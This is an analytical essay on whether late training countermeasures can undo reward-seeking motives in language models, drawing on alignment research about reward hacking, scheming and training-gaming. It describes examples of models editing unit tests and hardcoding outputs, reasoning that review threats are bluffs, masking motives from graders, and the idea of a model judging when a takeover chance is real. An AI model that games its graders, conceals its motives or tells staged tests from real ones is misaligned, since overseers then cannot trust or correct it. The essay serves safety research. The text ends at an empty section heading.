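# Can countermeasures applied late in training undo reward-seeking motives formed earlier?

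## What reward-seeking is and what counts as a late countermeasure

Reward-seeking is a language model's tendency, learned in training, to choose actions because of what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as test cases, a human rater, a monitor or a reward model (a second model that predicts human ratings). Developers build graders to reward what they want, so on most training tasks a reward-seeking model behaves like a model that does what they intend. The two behave differently when the grader has a flaw or when no grader is present. Developers often discover such flaws only well into training. They then fix the flaws or add honesty training near the end. Researchers disagree about whether these late measures change the model's motives or only its behavior while it is being scored.

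Suppose a coding model is partway through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task is to fix a faulty function, and the grader gives full marks if the unit tests pass. On one attempt the model fails to find the fault, opens the test file and rewrites the expected values to match the wrong output. The tests pass, so the algorithm makes similar attempts more likely, and after several thousand tasks the model routinely edits tests. An engineer notices and makes the test files read-only.

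The logs don't show what the model has learned by this point. It may have a reflex to open the test file whenever a test fails. It may aim to pass tests by any route, without any concept of a scorer. Or it may work out what the scorer checks in each task and then produce that, which is reward-seeking. With the test file locked, the reflex leads to a permission error and no reward, so further training should gradually remove it. A model that aims to pass tests has to find another route, perhaps by hardcoding the expected outputs, and if the engineer blocks that too, it has to fix the function. A reward-seeker also ends up fixing the function, but it does so because it infers from the lock what the grader will now accept. From then on, its logs look like those of a model that was trying to fix the function all along. The lock itself only changes which future attempts score well, and any change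 to the model's weights has to come from the training that follows.

A hardened environment is a task whose known loopholes have been closed. A measure against reward-seeking, such as hardening or penalties for the hacks that reviewers catch, counts as a late countermeasure when it begins only after the model has trained for some time in exploitable environments. Lateness therefore depends on the model's earlier training. If two companies locked the same files in the same week, one before its model's first RL task and the other after its model had collected full marks for ten thousand edited tests, only the second lock would be late. Closing a loophole halfway through a run is a borderline case if no attempt ever found it, because the loophole never earned a reward and so never shaped an update.

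### What each stage of training can teach about rewards

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Nothing scores its behavior at this stage. But the text includes machine-learning papers, forum threads about gamed benchmarks and stories about machines that cheat, so the model can learn what a reward model is and how programmers fool unit tests, whether or not it tends to act on that knowledge.

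In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate worked examples. The model's own attempts aren't scored, so it cannot discover an exploit this way, but it can copy one from the examples, or copy a whole disposition. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be sycophantic, each towards a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version then sided with the authority it had learned to please. A model can therefore learn to follow the grader without reinforcement learning, although developers ordinarily have no reason to fine-tune for this.

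Capabilities-focused RL, on tasks such as coding and mathematics, is the first stage of training that scores the model's own attempts, so it is the first in which working out what the grader rewards can raise the score. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside the model caused the high-scoring behaviour (the principle of behavioral selection). Because the score doesn't depend on the motive, a top score for a correct function reinforces an effort to help the user and an effort to satisfy the checker equally, if both led to the same code.

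Safety training usually follows, with graders scoring honesty and good conduct. Ajeya Cotra described the ordinary workflow in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022): developers notice a bad behaviour, build situations where the model could engage in it, penalise the model when it does, and then test it on new situations of the same kind. A model can learn from this either that it should be honest or that graders now reward honesty, and both lessons earn the same score on these tasks.

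Training may or may not continue during deployment. Cotra assumes that developers keep updating the model on its performance in real work, so a grader is still present. If they don't, the weights stay fixed and the model acts on what it learned in earlier stages. It may still be monitored, and Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a grader too. Developers also don't always keep the stages separate. For example, a model can return to coding tasks after a round of safety training.

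### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is the behaviour of getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. It may or may not come from a reward-seeking motive. Højmark and colleagues give an example without that motive, in which a model has learned the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, using a one-line instruction in a common Python testing tool. The model never reasons about rewards. It would presumably add the line just as readily for a user who wanted the tests to run and wasn't scoring it.

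The logs don't reveal the reverse case, in which a reward-seeking model behaves well. One evaluation in the same study has the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gives it a task it cannot finish without that tool. A model that believes graders are scoring honesty may keep the promise and report that it failed, just as a trustworthy model would. If it believed that graders reward finishing by any means, it would break the promise.

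Højmark and colleagues therefore define behaviour as reward-seeking to the extent that changing the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences changes the behaviour. They give an example from late in a capabilities-focused RL run at OpenAI. A user asks for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The model wrote down its motive in this case, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them, and what it states often doesn't match what it does. A model that reasons about oversight, which researchers call metagaming, also isn't necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may think about the grader and then disregard it.

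Reward hacking and reward-seeking often occur together in practice. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which stumbled into exploits, with recent ones, which often reason about how graders evaluate them and then take several deliberate steps towards a high score. Højmark and colleagues expect models with elaborate, general hacks to be reward-seekers more often than models with one narrow trick. Hacking is therefore a reasonable place to look for the motive, but if a model stops hacking, that is not good evidence that it has lost the motive.

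A reward-seeker can want the grader's approval as an end in itself (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else (instrumental reward-seeking). An instrumental reward-seeker might score well so that training leaves some other goal unmodified. The definition by cause and effect covers both kinds, since both seek the grader's approval as long as a grader is present. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know what happens once the grader is gone.

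### Removal, masking and no effect

If a late countermeasure has removed the motive, the model's beliefs about the grader no longer affect what it does. It fixes the faulty function because the user asked for a fix, and it would do the same if it were certain that nobody would ever run a test. Its behavior should therefore be the same whether or not it believes it is being graded.

Masking occurs when the behaviour or the stated reasoning disappears but the motive stays. The model stops editing tests, or stops mentioning graders in its reasoning, because it has learned that graders penalise such things, so ordinary checks find nothing wrong. Once the model believes nobody is grading, it loses that reason to behave well, though what it will do instead is hard to predict. A terminal reward-seeker then has nothing to gain from honesty or from cheating, and probably falls back on old habits or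 whatever takes least effort. An instrumental reward-seeker is free to act on the goal it was protecting.

The countermeasure may also leave the motive unchanged and visible. For example, after an engineer locks the test files, the model hardcodes the outputs instead, and its reasoning still discusses what the grader will check. When nobody is grading, it behaves as it did before the lock. Developers can therefore use an ungraded trial to distinguish removal from masking, but not masking from no effect. For that, they have to look at graded tasks, where an unaffected model still reveals the motive by exploiting any open loophole it finds. If no loophole is left, they can distinguish the two only by the model's stated reasoning. Results can also be mixed, since a model may follow its grader in some kinds of task and not in others, and a countermeasure may weaken the tendency without ending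 it.

An ungraded trial is hard to run because a model may not believe a prompt that tells it nobody is watching. Højmark and colleagues found such claims too unreliable for measurement, so they changed the model's beliefs through further training instead. Cotra makes the related point that penalising a model for misbehaving in staged temptations shifts its incentive towards judging how likely it is that a given temptation is staged. She passes on a suggestion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a capable model judging whether a chance to seize control is real could wait for an event too difficult to fake in training, such as someone factoring an extremely large number.

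### Where the question comes from

Cotra's essay describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. Magma makes what she calls a naive safety effort, in which it works hard to make Alex behave acceptably in every situation its staff can think to test but takes no special steps to prevent an AI takeover. Because the human raters have biases and blind spots, a deceptive answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one, and Alex understands its own training well enough to recognise when this is the case. Training for high scores therefore pushes Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly going against the developers' intent wherever that scores better.

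Cotra then considers the obvious remedies, including more careful raters, more varied tasks and large penalties for bad behaviour discovered later. She argues that each one changes which behaviour earns the most reward, but Alex still pursues reward. With more careful raters, for example, Alex has reason to exploit the blind spots of careful people. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as pursuing reward directly, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that deceit would earn more. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that training finds the highest-scoring strategy. Cotra considers the objection that training might settle on honesty first and stay there, but thinks it brittle to rely on training falling short in such a convenient way.

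The best-known objection came the same year, when Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that rewarding a model makes it want reward. In his account, reward updates the model by strengthening the computations that were running when the reward arrived. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, those computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the robot should come to care about rubbish and bins. It may later understand what the button does and still have no motive to press it. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if, when it can't have both, it reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task. This is a narrower class than reward-seekers as Højmark and colleagues define them. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that want other things.

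Turner's reply addresses the objection that a robot might hit the button by chance early in training and get hooked on it. He answers that developers should keep the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it would do. He grants that he had not analysed systems that go through language-model pretraining before RL. In a later post, *2025 era reward hacking*, he concedes that such systems already know what reward is when RL begins, which makes him less sceptical than he was. But he maintains that the hacks seen so far are unintended solutions to tasks, not signs that the models want the reward signal itself. A commenter on that post places OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in between. In the commenter's view, o3 tries to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to human intention, since tampering with test code can count, but it probably would not seize its own reward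 signal if it could.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) supplied much of the vocabulary that researchers now use. Building on Cotra, he calls a model a training-gamer if it understands the process that trains it and aims at reward on the episode, where "reward" loosely means any feedback used to update the model. Terminal training-gamers want this reward for its own sake, while schemers want it as a way to gain power later. He puts the chance that standard methods produce a schemer at about 25 percent, given a somewhat better than human-level model that has coherent goals and understands its own situation. He is unsure whether a schemer could protect its goals by performing well, since training would keep adjusting the model. One of the easy precautions he suggests is more intensive adversarial training (Cotra's staged temptations) before the model understands its situation, so here again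 a measure's effect depends partly on when it is applied.

Cotra's argument does not predict whether late countermeasures would work. She says she assumes a naive safety effort to see what happens without anything better, not because she believes in it. Her forecast could be right about a run in which nobody takes specific countermeasures and still leave open what happens if somebody takes them at the first RL task, or at the ten-thousandth. Her central comparison, between the reward that honesty would earn over the whole of training and the reward that gaming would earn, ignores the order of the tasks. That order matters if training is path-dependent, meaning that a model's final motives depend on the sequence of its training as well as on what the last stage rewards. The appendices to her essay briefly suggest that a model which exploits a security hole for reward even once strengthens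 the inclination that led it to do so, and that a later penalty "may not be enough to reverse the inclinations". If instead the last stage decides the model's motives, a developer who locks the test files at the end of training loses nothing by having waited. If Cotra's suggestion is right, waiting makes reward-seeking harder to undo, and developers tend to wait because a hack that shows up in the training logs has usually earned its reward already.

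## The case that late countermeasures arrive too late

There are three reasons to doubt that late countermeasures will work, and any one of them could be right without the others. Early habits may limit what later training can change. A model that already reasons about graders may treat safety training as one more grader to satisfy. And after a long stretch of capabilities-focused RL, a model may start safety training with the skills needed to game it.

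### How early habits limit later training

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out that when path dependence is high, a small change in training can greatly affect how the finished model acts in unfamiliar situations, and early interventions can be especially powerful.

RL has a source of path dependence that ordinary pretraining lacks, because the model produces the attempts it learns from. In pretraining, a model's habits don't affect which text it trains on next. An RL update can only strengthen or weaken something that occurred in an attempt, so a model that never tries an approach gets no feedback on the reward it would have earned.

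Suppose graders catch a model using a hack a few times early in training and penalise it, and the model stops. A subtler version would escape the graders and earn more reward than honest work, but the model doesn't discover it because it no longer tries anything similar. Say the hack appeared in one attempt in twenty before the penalties and one in a million afterwards. Over the next 100,000 attempts, the old rate would have produced about 5,000 hacks. At the new rate, there is about a one in ten chance of seeing any.

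This mechanism helps a developer who hardens environments early, since a few penalties can protect the model from loopholes that nobody has found yet, but it is a problem for one who hardens them late. After a long run of exploitable tasks, the model may begin nearly every attempt by working out what the grader checks, and hardly ever fix a function simply because the user asked. Closing the loopholes doesn't make the rare motive more common, because training keeps reinforcing the habitual one, which now leads to a correct fix and full marks. Cotra similarly suggests that one rewarded exploit strengthens an inclination which later penalties may not reverse.

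However, an early penalty lasts because the model has stopped hacking and training has no hacks to reinforce, whereas a habit that appears in nearly every attempt gives training thousands of chances to weaken it. If the habit starts to lower reward, as reflexively opening the test file does once the file is locked, it should fade fairly quickly however old it is. Path dependence therefore preserves reward-seeking only if reward-seeking still scores about as well as the alternatives after hardening, and if the alternatives are too rare for training to reinforce.

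Developers can also fine-tune the model on worked examples, so they don't have to wait for it to stumble on a better motive by itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this. The researchers made three sycophantic versions of gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader, and the version meant to please users turned out weakest. It still favoured the grader slightly over the user on three of the four coding evaluations, but it had moved towards the user compared with the original model. During development, the lean towards the grader shrank as the researchers added more varied examples and more passes through them.

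This is only slight evidence about path dependence. The researchers weren't trying to remove reward-seeking, and they suspect that the model's training to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests also interfered. They also think that so little fine-tuning probably teaches surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Still, the old inclination seems more likely to have slowed later training than to have blocked it.

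### Safety training as one more grader

A reward-seeker acts on a preference for doing what the grader rewards and a belief about what the grader rewards. When safety training penalises a dishonest answer, changing either the preference or the belief could raise the next score. The pessimistic argument is that training mostly changes the belief, so the model learns that graders reward honesty in similar situations but keeps its preference for doing what they reward. Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may be hard to train away for this reason.

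Their paper also explains why the usual remedy for a misdirected goal may fail against reward-seeking. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The remedy is to add levels where the coin is elsewhere, so that running right no longer earns the reward. Developers can't separate reward from the grader's approval in this way. A model that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims, so training has little or nothing to penalise.

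*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, extends the argument to a reward-seeker that wrongly predicts what its graders want. A model may recognise that a scenario tests its alignment but lose marks because it guesses that the graders want it to follow instructions, when they want it to refuse a dangerous instruction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may find it easier to slightly adjust its prediction of what graders want than to start reasoning from the principles OpenAI wants it to follow.

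If that is what happens, models learn less from safety training than its results suggest. A model that has come to value honesty should be honest in places the training never covered, but one that has learned that graders penalise broken promises in coding tasks has no reason to keep a factory's emissions log honestly unless it thinks someone is grading that too. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that alignment training on capable reward-seekers may increasingly fail to carry over to settings nobody can supervise.

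The evidence for this is indirect. Changing what a late checkpoint of o3 believed about its grader moved its rate of promise-breaking between 87 and 9 percent, so a belief can make such a model look honest without any change in what it wants. But the researchers changed the belief with invented documents, and they didn't test how safety training would affect the checkpoints. They also cite an earlier experiment, by some of the same people, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They call this support preliminary and present the argument as a hypothesis.

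I think the best reply starts from the exploitable tasks earlier in training.

Suppose a model that wants to do what its developers intend gets a lower score because it won't hardcode the answer to a broken test. Training could teach it to care about its score, or it could leave that preference alone and teach the model that its developers like hardcoded answers. If training generally changes beliefs before preferences, capabilities-focused RL should usually produce models that still want to do what their developers intend but are mistaken about what that is. Accurate information could then correct them at any time.

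A pessimist therefore has to explain why training could change preferences early but not later. Path dependence is one possible explanation, if motives are easy to change at first and become fixed with use. Another is that the mistaken belief about developers becomes harder to maintain. A model that has edited tests, skipped checks and hardcoded outputs, sometimes against explicit instructions, can hardly keep believing that its developers wanted all of it, but the grader did accept it every time. During safety training, an accurate belief about the grader is again enough for a high score, so the preference for reward could survive. Even so, an update to billions of weights may not separate beliefs from preferences this neatly, and a penalty may weaken both.

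### The state of the model when safety training begins

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who worked on both the metagaming post and the Højmark study, argues that a model may already be able to game safety training when that training starts. He gave this as his personal opinion in the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about how o3's reasoning changed during capabilities-focused RL.

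The experiment in that post resembles the earlier example of the random odd number, with a hint in the prompt that disobeying would earn reward. By the end of capabilities-focused RL, the model followed the hint more often than it had earlier, and more often than the released o3 did. It still followed the hint when the experimenters wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being unreadable, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some of those cases, it had concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

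Schoen points out that the model was in this condition when it entered real alignment training. He had no excerpts to share from OpenAI's own alignment environments, but in similar environments from earlier research, the model reasoned explicitly about reward. He concludes that it was more feasible than he had expected for models of that generation, which he dates to about late 2024, to discover both strategies and motives for gaming their training by that stage.

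Running safety training first might not solve the problem. Another participant in the discussion suggested that safety training undoes or at least masks the drive toward reward, and that more RL would probably bring it back. Schoen had the same impression. If they are right, developers would have to harden the capabilities tasks themselves, because training on those tasks would bring the drive back no matter how much safety training came first. This pattern also fits poorly with strong path dependence, because a drive that fades and returns with each stage looks like a product of the most recent training, unless safety training had only hidden it.

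A critic in the same discussion objected that the hack in the toy experiment is too blatant to be worrying in the way Schoen suggests. A model protecting some long-term goal would probably pass up such an obvious hack, so a model that uses it is more likely to want reward on the current task, and developers can see that. Schoen answered that nothing in training had yet penalised the model for looking misaligned, so using the hack had no downside for it. A model with a long-term goal could also have picked up the habit of going for reward because the habit served it well. Schoen said "we can't tell what it is" about the kind of reward-seeker the model was, but he doubted that it was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, since it wasn't capable of long tasks.

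Schoen's argument also depends on skill at reading coding graders carrying over to honesty graders. The metagaming post gives some reason to doubt that the skill had carried over in this case. In one test, the model must answer a survey privately and then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. Over capabilities-focused RL, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward in this test, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. If the model was trying to satisfy an alignment grader, it did so poorly. But safety training provides the feedback that such a model lacks, so it could improve.

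### If developers can detect the motive

Detecting reward-seeking would weaken all of these arguments, some more than others. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that models which want reward on the current task will probably be noticeable at first. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside a sealed container. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers will see this and may not deploy it. Developers can also keep some high-quality checks out of training and use them to look for hacks. These methods may show that something is wrong without showing which motive is behind it, and an honest test works only if the model believes the offer.

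Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the reward earned in training. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, though being aware of a grader isn't the same as wanting its approval.

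If such methods work, the argument from path dependence matters much less in practice. A developer who audits checkpoints during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend, could find the last one without the motive, harden the environments and resume from there. The hardening would then come before the motive had formed, so strong path dependence would help the developer. Schoen's argument also weakens, because a developer who tests the model before safety training can avoid starting that training with a reward-seeker. The developer would still want to know whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect another goal, which a test for reward-seeking alone can't show.

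The argument about beliefs and preferences is the strongest, because a detector that influences training becomes another grader. Redwood Research warns that a model trained against honest tests might learn not to believe them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn on the OpenAI blog that training against a model's stated reasoning, or against probes of its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. A detector kept out of training avoids this problem, but it only shows that the motive is still there.

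Repeatedly discarding the models that fail can also select for motives that are harder to find. Redwood Research's main example is a model that wants to keep its influence over how the deployed system behaves, and will give up reward to do so. Such a model has reason to behave well in an honest test. Developers who keep finding misalignment have to choose between deploying a model they know is misaligned, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can also put them behind, because they have to repeat the training they threw away.

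## The case that later training can still change the motive

If training on repaired tasks can replace a reward-seeking motive, a developer who finds the motive late in a run doesn't have to return to an earlier checkpoint. The best argument that it might comes from the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed in December 2025. They argue that an AI's motives depend on everything its training has reinforced, so later training can weaken a motive that exploitable environments strengthened. The behavioral selection model is meant to predict motives in general, not to defend late countermeasures, and Mallen is pessimistic about some of those countermeasures in later posts.

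### How selection acts on motives

Mallen and Shlegeris treat a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence what the network does. Examples include closing every bracket, or working out what the grader checks and then producing it. When an attempt scores well, reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that caused it. Turner described much the same mechanism to argue that rewarding a model doesn't make it want reward. Mallen and Shlegeris treat wanting reward as one more pattern that can gain or lose influence.

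One way to predict which motives will win out is to trace what each one causes. For example, a motive leads the model to edit a test, the test passes, the grader gives full marks, and the update strengthens the motive. The motive therefore still influences the model when the company deploys it, and that influence may have further effects, such as power over later events. A motive is fit to the extent that acting on it in training helps it keep its influence through deployment.

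Fitness alone doesn't determine which motive training produces, because several motives can lead to the same actions and so be equally fit. The result then depends on a prior, meaning everything apart from reward that makes one motive more likely than another. For example, a motive may be more likely because pretraining made it common or because it is simple for a network to represent.

An example with invented numbers shows how the prior and the selection combine. Suppose that after pretraining the wish to help the user has 100 times the influence of reward-seeking, and that each update in an exploitable environment multiplies reward-seeking's relative influence by 1.01. After 1,000 updates, that influence has grown about 21,000-fold, so reward-seeking leads by roughly 210 to 1. Engineers then harden the tasks, and each update now multiplies the relative influence of the wish to help by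 1.01 instead. The two motives are level after about 540 more updates, and after 1,000 more the original lead of 100 to 1 is back. Reversing the order of the two phases would give the same result. But if both motives score equally well on the hardened tasks, the multiplier is 1, and reward-seeking keeps its lead however long the training lasts.

### Three families of motives

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three main families of motives that are as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers, which include terminal reward-seekers, want influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers seek high scores as a means to something that deployment would let them achieve, such as long-term power. The third family, "kludges", consists of mixtures of narrower drives. For example, a model with no concept of a score might want tests to pass and users to feel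 flattered. If its drives fit the training tasks closely enough, it scores as well as a fitness-seeker or schemer.

All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward can't determine which one develops. Redwood Research gives one reason the prior might favour fitness-seekers. Every task can strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere, whereas a drive to flatter users grows stronger only on tasks where flattery is rewarded. A schemer's goal applies just as widely, but the schemer also has to reason about why reward serves that goal.

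There is variety within the families too. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an attempt, but some training methods give separate rewards along the way. Training then reinforces each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

A model could care about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, and not about the whole attempt. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the two aims lead to identical behaviour. Redwood Research thinks the narrower aim may be safer, since it would be nearly impossible to seize control with one action. It might be easier for late training to move a model between two such similar aims than to turn a reward-seeker into a model that cares about its users.

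Another variant on the same list is a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned to think that users want whatever earns reward. It mostly behaves like a reward-seeker, though it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. The pessimist's distinction between changing beliefs and changing preferences helps the developer here, because the model's preference is already roughly right and its mistake is about what users want.

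### What fixing the grader changes

As long as the grader has flaws, a model with the motives its developers intended will score lower than it could. Suppose honest work solves 70 tasks in 100, and one task in ten has a loophole. A model willing to use the loopholes will also get full marks on about three of the 30 tasks it can't solve, so it scores about 73. Training keeps rewarding the motives that earn those three extra points. Closing the loopholes removes the advantage, so a model with the intended motives scores as well as its rivals. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, aims at a similar result while leaving the loopholes open.

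On the selection model, late hardening helps by stopping the pressure towards reward-seeking. This is worth doing at any stage, but equal scores don't create pressure away from reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Mallen published in May 2026, recommends better reward signals towards the end of training, especially for safety research, where good work is hard to check. The purpose is to make the model pursue something closer to what developers want, not to align it. A small amount of training might be enough, since a fitness-seeker mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward and can work out the rest, so it should respond quickly. If developers have a record of describing their graders truthfully, describing the grader in the prompt might be enough, with no training at all.

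So a sudden improvement after hardening isn't strong evidence that the motive has changed. A model with a mixture of narrow drives would have to lose its hacks more or less one at a time. If a model stops using many unrelated hacks after a few corrections, it was probably reasoning about something they had in common, which could be the grader or a mistaken idea of what its developers wanted.

The same post does list high-quality oversight as a way to prevent fitness-seeking, on the grounds that reinforcement learning will probably be the main influence on how a model tends to behave. It suggests getting the incentives right for at least some particularly influential part of training, but doesn't specify which part.

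### What fades with more training

A model starts reinforcement learning with a prior that includes habits learned by imitating human text. More training should gradually remove these habits wherever they reduce reward, since the model is no longer practising imitation. For this reason, Redwood Research expects attempts to instil good motives before reinforcement learning to become less effective as that stage grows. Anthropic raises a related worry about its persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant is largely a character the network learned to simulate in pretraining. It says that longer and more intensive later training may make assistants less like such characters.

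Later training's effect on earlier motives may help or harm a late countermeasure. If a model began to game its graders because it had read about machines that do so, enough training that gives gaming less reward could remove the habit. But the model also learned from human text how conscientious people behave, and if acting that way earns less reward, training will gradually remove that behavior too.

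Other parts of the prior don't fade, because they act throughout training. If one general goal is easier for a network to learn than many separate drives, it is still easier late in training. So a reward-seeker that training favored because its goal is general keeps that advantage after hardening.

Redwood Research applies to schemers a separate argument that unused parts of a motive may disappear. A schemer needs some computation that makes it seek reward only while reward serves its long-term goal. During training, reward always serves that goal, so this condition never affects what the model does. The computation may therefore disappear, leaving a model that wants reward or deployment for its own sake. Mallen presents this as something one might expect, not as a finding. He adds that some of a schemer's extra reasoning may be useful because it helps the model avoid looking bad when developers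 inspect it.

Training a reward-seeker in a hardened environment is most likely to weaken its search for loopholes, because that search no longer finds any. Inferring what the grader will reward is still useful to the model, since it still leads to full marks on every task. A long hardened phase might therefore leave the model worse at hacking but no less interested in the grader's approval.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning leaves more of a model's earlier training in place than the withering argument assumes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new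 task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. A new task can be solved in many ways, and reinforcement learning that uses the model's own attempts tends to find a solution close to the original model.

If this holds for motives, a reward-seeker that can already solve the hardened tasks will change very little. But the comparison concerns abilities, and KL divergence depends only on outputs, so two models with different motives but the same outputs on the hardened tasks are equally close to the original by this measure. The result makes it less likely that training removes old tendencies as a side effect, but it can't show which motive lies behind a correct answer.

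### Selection by developers

Developers also influence which motives reach deployment, beyond the effect of training itself. They test their models, discard or retrain the ones that look bad, and change how they train the next one. This iteration is a form of selection, since a motive has no influence in deployment if its model is never deployed. It can favor one motive over another even when both earn the same reward in training.

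Checks kept out of training can catch a model that hacks, but they give little evidence of why it hacks. A schemer may hack just as a reward-seeker does, because if it didn't, training would favour a different motive.

Honest tests, which openly offer to reward a model for behaving badly, give more direct evidence of its motive, because a strict reward-seeker should accept and a model with the intended motive should decline. Redwood Research thinks a small amount of long-term ambition wouldn't change a reward-seeker's choice, since the immediate reward would outweigh it. Developers could make the offer believable by building a reputation for honesty or training the model to trust them, though neither is certain to work.

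Suppose a company completes 100 training runs, of which 20 produce the intended motive, 60 produce strict reward-seekers and 20 produce influence-seekers, which want to be the ones doing the work in deployment. Honest tests catch 54 of the reward-seekers. The influence-seekers all pass, because accepting the offer would keep them from being deployed. Of the 46 models left, 20 have the intended motive and 20 are influence-seekers, so each group's share has risen from 20 to about 43 percent. If training produces a reward-seeker nearly every time, the company will have almost no models left to deploy after the tests.

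Redwood Research warns that honest tests can favour motives that seek deployment in this way. It thinks the effect could be substantial if developers watch the results throughout training and keep adjusting the incentives in response. Reward-seekers could also become influence-seekers. A model that has always pursued reward might naturally avoid anything that would get it removed, and might treat the offer in an honest test as a trap.

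The pressure towards such motives is probably strongest when the training tasks still reward hacking. A model then has to exploit its graders in training and look well behaved under inspection, and a model that is trying to get deployed is well suited to both. Hardening the tasks against hacking removes this conflict, because a model that does what its developers intend can now score well and pass inspection. Late hardening might therefore make developer iteration safer even if it doesn't directly change the motive.

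### Path dependence and reflection

Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model would be unhelpful if training were strongly path-dependent. In the example above with invented numbers, each motive can gain or lose influence at every update. That can't happen if the wish to help the user has become too rare to appear in the AI's attempts. Redwood Research therefore expects an AI's motives to be close to maximally fit mainly where selection is strong and no such barrier keeps training from finding the fittest motives.

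Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection, that the model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about what it wants may change its aims without any update to its weights. Mallen accepts this and says reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives.

Redwood Research describes how a reward-seeker's motive could change after training. In deployment, the model encounters convincing evidence that nobody is calculating a reward, so its goal gives it no basis for choosing what to do. It may fall back on other drives or act as though it were still in training, but it may also think about what to pursue instead, with unpredictable results. If one copy settles on an ambitious long-term goal, it has a reason to pass that goal on to other copies through shared notes and messages. A copy that seeks reward only on its current task has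 little reason to resist or to spread a goal of its own. Continued training in deployment would limit this drift because the model's actions would still have to score well, though it could act on a new goal on rare occasions.

Unlike path dependence, reflection weakens the case for late countermeasures even if hardened training does replace a motive, because the replacement might not last through months of deployment. But reflection can change early motives just as well as late ones, so it doesn't support the view that early training determines the final motive.

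### Moving a model from exploitable to hardened tasks

Under the selection model, the effect of moving to hardened tasks depends on the AI's earlier motives. If its hacks came from narrow drives, those drives now lose reward and should fade, while drives that lead to correct work grow stronger. Late hardening is most likely to succeed in this case. A schemer continues to score well, and if its extra reasoning fades over a long training run, it is more likely to become a fitness-seeker than to acquire the motives its developers intended.

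The length of each phase should also matter. A few hundred hardened tasks after ten thousand exploitable ones add little to the total selection on the model's motives, so they could improve its behaviour a great deal while barely changing those motives. Researchers could test this view against path dependence by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the hardened tasks first and the other with them last. If total selection determines motives, the copies should end up with similar ones. If early habits limit what later training can change, the copy that started on hardened tasks should seek reward less. If the copy that finished on hardened tasks seeks reward less, that would suggest that the most recent training matters more than either view implies.

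Training on hardened tasks removes a strict reward-seeking motive only if the intended motive earns more reward. Developers may still catch a strict reward-seeker with an honest test, and the prior may favour some other motive.

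## Whether a hardened environment puts any pressure on a reward-seeker

Hardening a task removes the extra reward that reward-seeking earned from the task's loopholes. Whether training then reduces reward-seeking depends on how well it scores compared with honest work, and on how often the model still tries honest work. A short calculation makes both points precise, but its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities in a language model.

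### How fast the share of reward-seeking changes

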